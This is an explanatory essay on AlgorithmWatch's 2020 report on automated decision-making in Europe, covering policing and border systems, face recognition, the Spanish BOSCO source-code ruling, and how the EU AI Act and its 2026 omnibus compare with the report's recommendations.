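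Baden-Württemberg dropped its burglary forecasting program, PRECOBS, in 2019 because of poor data quality, while Bavaria kept using the same software. Such forecasts depend on burglars returning to the same neighbourhood soon after a first break-in, so they need many recent cases with accurate times and places. Hesse, Berlin, Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia each ran a different burglary tool. Comparing them would have been informative, but AlgorithmWatch cites no results for any of them. Adensamer and Klausner note in *Automation in Policing* that police elsewhere have also stopped using some predictive tools.

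Other German systems rate people instead of places. Since 2017 the federal criminal police have used a questionnaire called RADAR-iTE to sort "militant Salafists" already known to them into three threat levels. Like Spain's VioGén, it assesses individuals, so an error affects one identifiable person.

Ó Fathaigh and Appelman also report that the Dutch justice minister told parliament in February 2020 that the police were not using AI on a large scale. The only concrete example he gave was their online form for reporting internet fraud. He also confirmed that the police used algorithmic systems throughout the force. Both statements can be true if AI is defined narrowly, so members of parliament who ask only about AI may not be told about a system such as a crime map.

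### Lie detection at the border

iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project, combined face matching, an automated lie detector and a risk score. Travellers from outside the EU would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam before their journey, and software would look for signs of deception in their faces. The system then calculated a score and alerted a human officer if it judged a traveller risky. Hungary, Latvia and Greece took part, and the project ended in August 2019.

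The Greek pilot did not test the lie detector on real travellers. After an information request, Homo Digitalis' *Input Thematic report on Race Borders and Digital Technologies* (2020) reported that border guards and police officers had mainly played the travellers. Chelioudakis (2020), in *Greece*, adds that project staff did so as well. Actors are good enough for checking whether the cameras and databases work together, but they are a poor test of a lie detector, since an officer pretending to smuggle something has nothing to fear if he is caught, and an honest traveller may be nervous for many reasons. The pilot therefore did not show how accurate the detector would be at a real border. The project described the system as a prototype not yet suitable for use.

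Chelioudakis recounts that Homo Digitalis petitioned the Greek parliament in November 2018, asking why the project's technical reports and its legal and ethical evaluations were confidential. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency for access to the same documents. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had to release material of general interest, such as parts of the ethical and legal assessments, but could withhold details of the technology to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer appealed for wider access, and the Court of Justice rejected the appeal in September 2023.

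Germany's asylum office already used automated identity checks every day. Since 2017, its staff have been able to run software on an asylum seeker's phone to help establish where the person comes from. If someone has no valid papers, another program analyses a two-minute voice recording and gives a percentage for how closely the speech matches a dialect.

Two much larger EU systems were still plans in 2020. The Entry/Exit System (EES) records the fingerprints and facial images of non-EU nationals on short stays and replaces passport stamps. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will check applications from visitors who don't need a visa against security and migration databases before they travel. AlgorithmWatch expected both in 2022. The EES started on 12 October 2025, and member states had until 10 April 2026 to introduce it at all their external border crossings.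 The EU then scheduled ETIAS for the last quarter of 2026.

For most travellers the EES only verifies identity, but it also creates a database that border guards can search and that police can access under certain conditions. Ann-Charlotte Nygård of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency warned in 2019 that ETIAS might disadvantage people from an ethnic group with high migration rates, or people convicted in their home country for being gay. She wanted experts from several disciplines to help audit the algorithms for discrimination.

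### Has face recognition become normal?

Police use of live face recognition in the UK has grown since the report. The government announced ten new camera vans for seven police forces in August 2025, and in January 2026 it said it would increase the fleet to 50 and make the technology available to every force in England and Wales. London's Metropolitan Police has also tried fixed cameras in Croydon. The government only began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, more than five years after the Bridges appeal. That same month the Home Office published tests of the software used to search the national police database. At some settings, the software wrongly matched Black and Asian people more often than white people, a kind of bias the Court of Appeal had told police to look for.

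Live face scanning on streets is still an exception in the EU, and the AI Act now restricts it, but the exceptions are growing. Police in Frankfurt began live face recognition around the main railway station in summer 2025, five years after Seehofer withdrew his bill. In March 2025 Hungary allowed its police to use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, which that year included Budapest Pride. Belgian police may use face recognition in a judicial investigation or to search their own photographs, according to the chair of the police oversight body, cited in The Brussels Times' *Belgian police may use facial recognition software, but not always*. They still may not scan everyone who arrives at Brussels Airport.

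Chiusi's warning has proved more accurate for searches of stored photographs than for live cameras. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch reported that the EU was studying whether to add facial images to Prüm, the network through which national police forces search each other's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records. The EU adopted a regulation to do so in 2024. These searches usually start from a particular investigation, so they are far more limited than the constant surveillance Chiusi feared, but they attract much less public attention than camera vans.

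## What did it recommend, and did it influence the EU AI Act?

AlgorithmWatch made seven demands, mainly to the EU institutions and national governments, and grouped them under transparency, accountability and public competence.

To increase transparency, the report called for EU law to require every member state to keep a public register of the automated decision-making systems its authorities use. Each entry would give the system's purpose, explain its logic and name its developer, in a form that people could easily read and computers could process. The report also called for researchers, journalists and civil-society groups to have a legal right to training data and results, with tighter safeguards for personal data.

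AlgorithmWatch's accountability recommendations were effective audits, support for watchdog groups, and a ban on public uses of face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance. It admitted that it did not yet know how audits should work and listed nine sets of open questions, including what information auditors need and who audits the auditors. AlgorithmWatch is itself a watchdog group, so it had an interest in recommending support for such groups.

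AlgorithmWatch recommended that each country improve public competence by setting up an independent centre of expertise to monitor ADM systems and advise government and industry. The centre would have no regulatory powers. AlgorithmWatch also wanted a wider public debate, in plainer language, and programmes to teach digital literacy.

### Why disclosure was not enough

AlgorithmWatch asked for more than disclosure because some countries already had transparency laws that achieved little. France had required authorities to disclose their algorithms since 2016, but parliament later exempted the ones that universities use to rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. A student union sued for access and lost in the highest administrative court in 2019. Chiusi's conclusion that governments can carve out exceptions "at will" is a little too strong, because France's Constitutional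 Council ruled in April 2020 that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round, though that is too late for students who want to know the criteria before they apply.

Spanish law requires quality control, supervision and audits of automated administrative decisions, including the source code, but public bodies rarely shared details of their automated decision-making systems. In Poland, anyone who discloses the algorithms or risk indicators of STIR, a system that looks for bank accounts used for illegal activities, faces up to five years in prison. Some secrecy is easiest to justify in fraud detection, but the threat of prison may deter an official from warning the public that the indicators are wrong.

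### BOSCO and the Spanish Supreme Court

AlgorithmWatch placed some hope in a Spanish complaint that it thought could set a European precedent. The complaint argued that every ADM system in public administration "should be made public by default". The recommendations don't name the software, but the complaint was very probably about BOSCO, which checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Electricity suppliers enter an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns one of three results (qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be checked) but gives no reasons to people who do not qualify.

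Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council gave Civio the technical specification and test results but refused the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. Civio argued in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) that the public should be able to see the algorithms that affect people's rights, and that intellectual property was only an excuse for hiding them.

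Spain's Supreme Court agreed with much of this on 11 September 2025. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) orders the state to give Civio BOSCO's code. The judges gave little weight to intellectual property because the state had written the program itself to carry out a public duty, not to sell it.

Security was the harder issue. A government expert had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and reach records of applicants' disabilities or of gender violence against them. The judges accepted that disclosure makes vulnerabilities more severe, but they reasoned that this is true of any program, so nobody could ever obtain source code if that risk alone justified secrecy. Outside scrutiny can also uncover flaws, and Spain had published the code of its own COVID-19 tracing app. A description of what BOSCO was meant to do was not enough, because only the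 code would show whether the program followed the law.

Wisner Glusko's *The Impact of the Bosco Case* calls the ruling a turning point, and it is one for people who request source code in Spain, but it falls well short of "public by default". The Tribunal Supremo held that transparency may sometimes require access to the code, and it suggested that the state could make Civio promise confidentiality or forbid it to pass the code on. People must also know that a system exists before they can ask for its code, a problem that a public register would solve. Civio also waited almost seven years from its first complaint. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries.

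### The debate in Brussels

The EU had been discussing a law on AI for more than a year when the report came out. Ursula von der Leyen had promised one within her first 100 days as Commission president, but in February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, a set of proposals for consultation. It suggested binding requirements, such as testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI, and voluntary quality labels for other uses.

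AlgorithmWatch agreed that rules should depend on risk, but it wanted public authorities to disclose all their ADM systems, whatever the risk. In its reply to the consultation, it also warned that the White Paper might not cover VioGén, the Spanish police tool for domestic violence, or Ghostwriter, a program that detects exam fraud. Critics called the definition of "high-risk" vague and circular.

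The consultation drew 1,215 replies, including 352 from companies and business associations and 160 from civil society. Of the respondents, 42.5% agreed with limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk uses and 30.6% had doubts. Respondents were self-selected, so the percentages don't measure public opinion, but they show that the Commission's central idea was controversial.

Face recognition caused the sharpest dispute. A leaked draft of the White Paper included a three-to-five-year moratorium on live face recognition in public places. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, also called for a "pause", though officials added that this would not stop national governments from using the technology under existing rules. The Commission dropped the moratorium from the final version and asked for a "broad European debate" instead. Chiusi saw this as a lack of political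 courage.

### How does the adopted law compare?

The EU AI Act of 2024 is stricter on face recognition than the White Paper but weaker than AlgorithmWatch wanted. Article 5 prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with three main exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that allows this and, except in emergencies, approval from a court or an independent authority. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without these exceptions but accepted them in negotiations with national governments.

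The exceptions limit the purpose, time and place of a search, but a camera used to find one missing child still scans everyone who walks past. The ban doesn't cover shops or football clubs, which remain subject to the GDPR, and it doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. Under Article 26, police generally need authorisation to search recordings for a particular suspect, but not when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from evidence of the crime.

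Article 5 also contains bans that were not among AlgorithmWatch's seven demands, including one on software that infers emotions at work or in schools. This ban might not cover the Polish bank's smile counter, because under the Act's preamble, detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses the smile to infer how the person feels.

Of the report's demands, the one for public registers came closest to being met. Article 71 of the AI Act creates an EU-wide database, and Article 49 requires companies to register their high-risk systems in it, stating each system's purpose and briefly describing its operating logic. Public authorities must register their use of these systems. Article 27 also requires them to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and a summary of the findings goes into the database. Under Article 26, they must tell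 people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which the Dutch government did not do with SyRI.

However, Article 49 puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control into a section of the EU database that the public can't see. Those entries leave out the operating logic and the summary of the rights assessment, so even regulators have to get these elsewhere. These are the areas where authorities have the most power over people, and the report had already found them especially secretive. A journalist who wants to know which police forces use a particular face recognition program will still have to file information requests.

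The AI Act mostly doesn't require independent audits. AlgorithmWatch used an international standard that defines an audit as "systematic, independent and documented". For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including welfare and education, the Act lets the company that provides a system check its own compliance. Such a check may be systematic and documented, but it isn't independent. Regulators can investigate later, and anyone, including a watchdog group, can send them a complaint, but the Act doesn't fund watchdog groups to do this work.

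The EU addressed data access through a different law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The Commission's first draft limited this to academics, while the final version also admits some non-profit research organisations. But the article doesn't apply to public authorities, so it would not help a researcher test a welfare agency's fraud model.

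Of the report's recommendations, the EU AI Act did the least to meet those on public competence. The Act created new regulators, but not the independent advisory centres that AlgorithmWatch wanted. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, weakened this to a requirement to take measures that "support the development" of staff knowledge. Neither version requires anyone to teach people about the AI systems used to assess them.

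### Software that may not count as AI

The biggest gap between the report and the Act is the definition of an AI system. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, as well as some basic data processing and simple statistical prediction. Some systems built on rules are still covered, since the European Union included "expert and knowledge-based systems" in the 2026 list of AI types for organisations that certify AI. Such a system may draw new conclusions from stored knowledge, while a simpler program just checks whether an income is below a limit.

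| System | How it reaches a result | Is it an AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's family benefits | Checks records against conditions in law | Probably not |
| BOSCO | Checks applicants against conditions in law | Probably not |
| Trelleborg's benefit decisions | Applies eligibility rules | Probably not |
| SyRI (stopped in 2020) | Adds up points for risk indicators | Depends on whether people chose the points or software derived them from data |
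| VioGén | Scores a police questionnaire, using research on past cases | Arguable |

These interpretations of the definition do not come from a court or regulator. If they are right, the Act does not cover some of the decisions that matter most to poor people. BOSCO can deny a family cheaper electricity, but the ministry would not have to enter the system in the EU database or assess its effects on fundamental rights under Article 27. The GDPR and national transparency laws still apply, and Civio won its case under one of these laws.

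An agency might have a reason to call its software simple, as the Dutch government did with SyRI. Under the Act, that claim could exempt a system from the rules, and the public would have little chance to check the claim without a register of all ADM systems.

### The dates after the digital omnibus

Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force, though the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and Parliament and the national governments agreed. The resulting omnibus law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules were due to start.

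- Rules for high-risk uses such as welfare, education and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
- Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- High-risk systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

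The last date matters most for the systems in the report. If VioGén counts as AI and its design does not change significantly, Spanish police have until August 2030 to comply, 23 years after they introduced it and almost ten years after the report. Public authorities will probably not have to register their systems before December 2027 either. The omnibus did not formally postpone the registration duty in Article 49, but that duty depends on the definition of a high-risk system in Article 6, which the omnibus did postpone.

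One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that tell companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. AlgorithmWatch had warned in 2020 that there were no agreed criteria for audits, and this was still largely true six years later.

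The omnibus also changed the rules for systems that companies use in a high-risk area but judge not to be high-risk. These systems stay in the database, but companies have to provide less information about them and no longer have to summarise their reasons for the exemption there. They must still document their assessment and show it to regulators on request. Outsiders will have less to go on, so they will find it harder to spot a company that has wrongly exempted itself.

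### Did the report influence the law?

Agreement between a report and a later law doesn't show that the report influenced it. The best direct evidence that this report reached people close to the AI Act is its launch event on 28 October 2020, where Chiusi presented the findings. The panel included Irina Orssich, the Commission's team leader for AI; Miapetra Kumpula-Natri and Sergey Lagodinsky, two members of the European Parliament who sat on its special committee on AI; and a government-affairs director from Microsoft. The Commission published its proposal less than six months later, so people close to the law heard the findings when they could still have used them.

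A citation of the report in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, a parliamentary study or an amendment would be stronger evidence of influence if it supported a particular article of the AI Act. Even that might not show influence, since officials also cite reports to defend decisions they have already made.

Much of what AlgorithmWatch recommended was under discussion before its report came out in October 2020. The report's chapter on the EU describes a draft parliamentary report on AI in policing and the courts that called for a moratorium on police face recognition, compulsory rights assessments and regular audits. The draft also called on governments to disclose which tools the police use, for which crimes and from which companies. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of risk in 2019, and Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in September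 2020. Automating Society did not introduce these ideas, though it may have strengthened the case for them.

The report's own effect is hard to isolate because AlgorithmWatch also lobbied in other ways. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated police software that assesses the risk to potential victims as high-risk, which addressed the concern about VioGén. But AlgorithmWatch had already raised that concern in its reply to the consultation, months before the report came out. The proposal included a database of the systems that companies sold, but did not require public authorities to register the ones they used. In November 2021 AlgorithmWatch and more than 100 other organisations jointly called for that requirement, and lawmakers later added it. This is probably the most plausible case of AlgorithmWatch helping to change the Act, though the credit would belong to the whole coalition, whose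 campaign began a year after the report.

AlgorithmWatch had contact with lawmakers, and the Act partly matches the report's recommendations, but the available evidence doesn't tie any article of the Act to the report. The demands that set AlgorithmWatch apart from other campaigners are a better test of influence, because lawmakers were less likely to have got them from someone else. The most distinctive demand was for public registers to cover every ADM system in the public sector, including simple rule-based programs. The law moved away from this breadth when Parliament and the national governments narrowed the definition of AI in the Commission's 2021 draft, which had included many logic-based and statistical methods.
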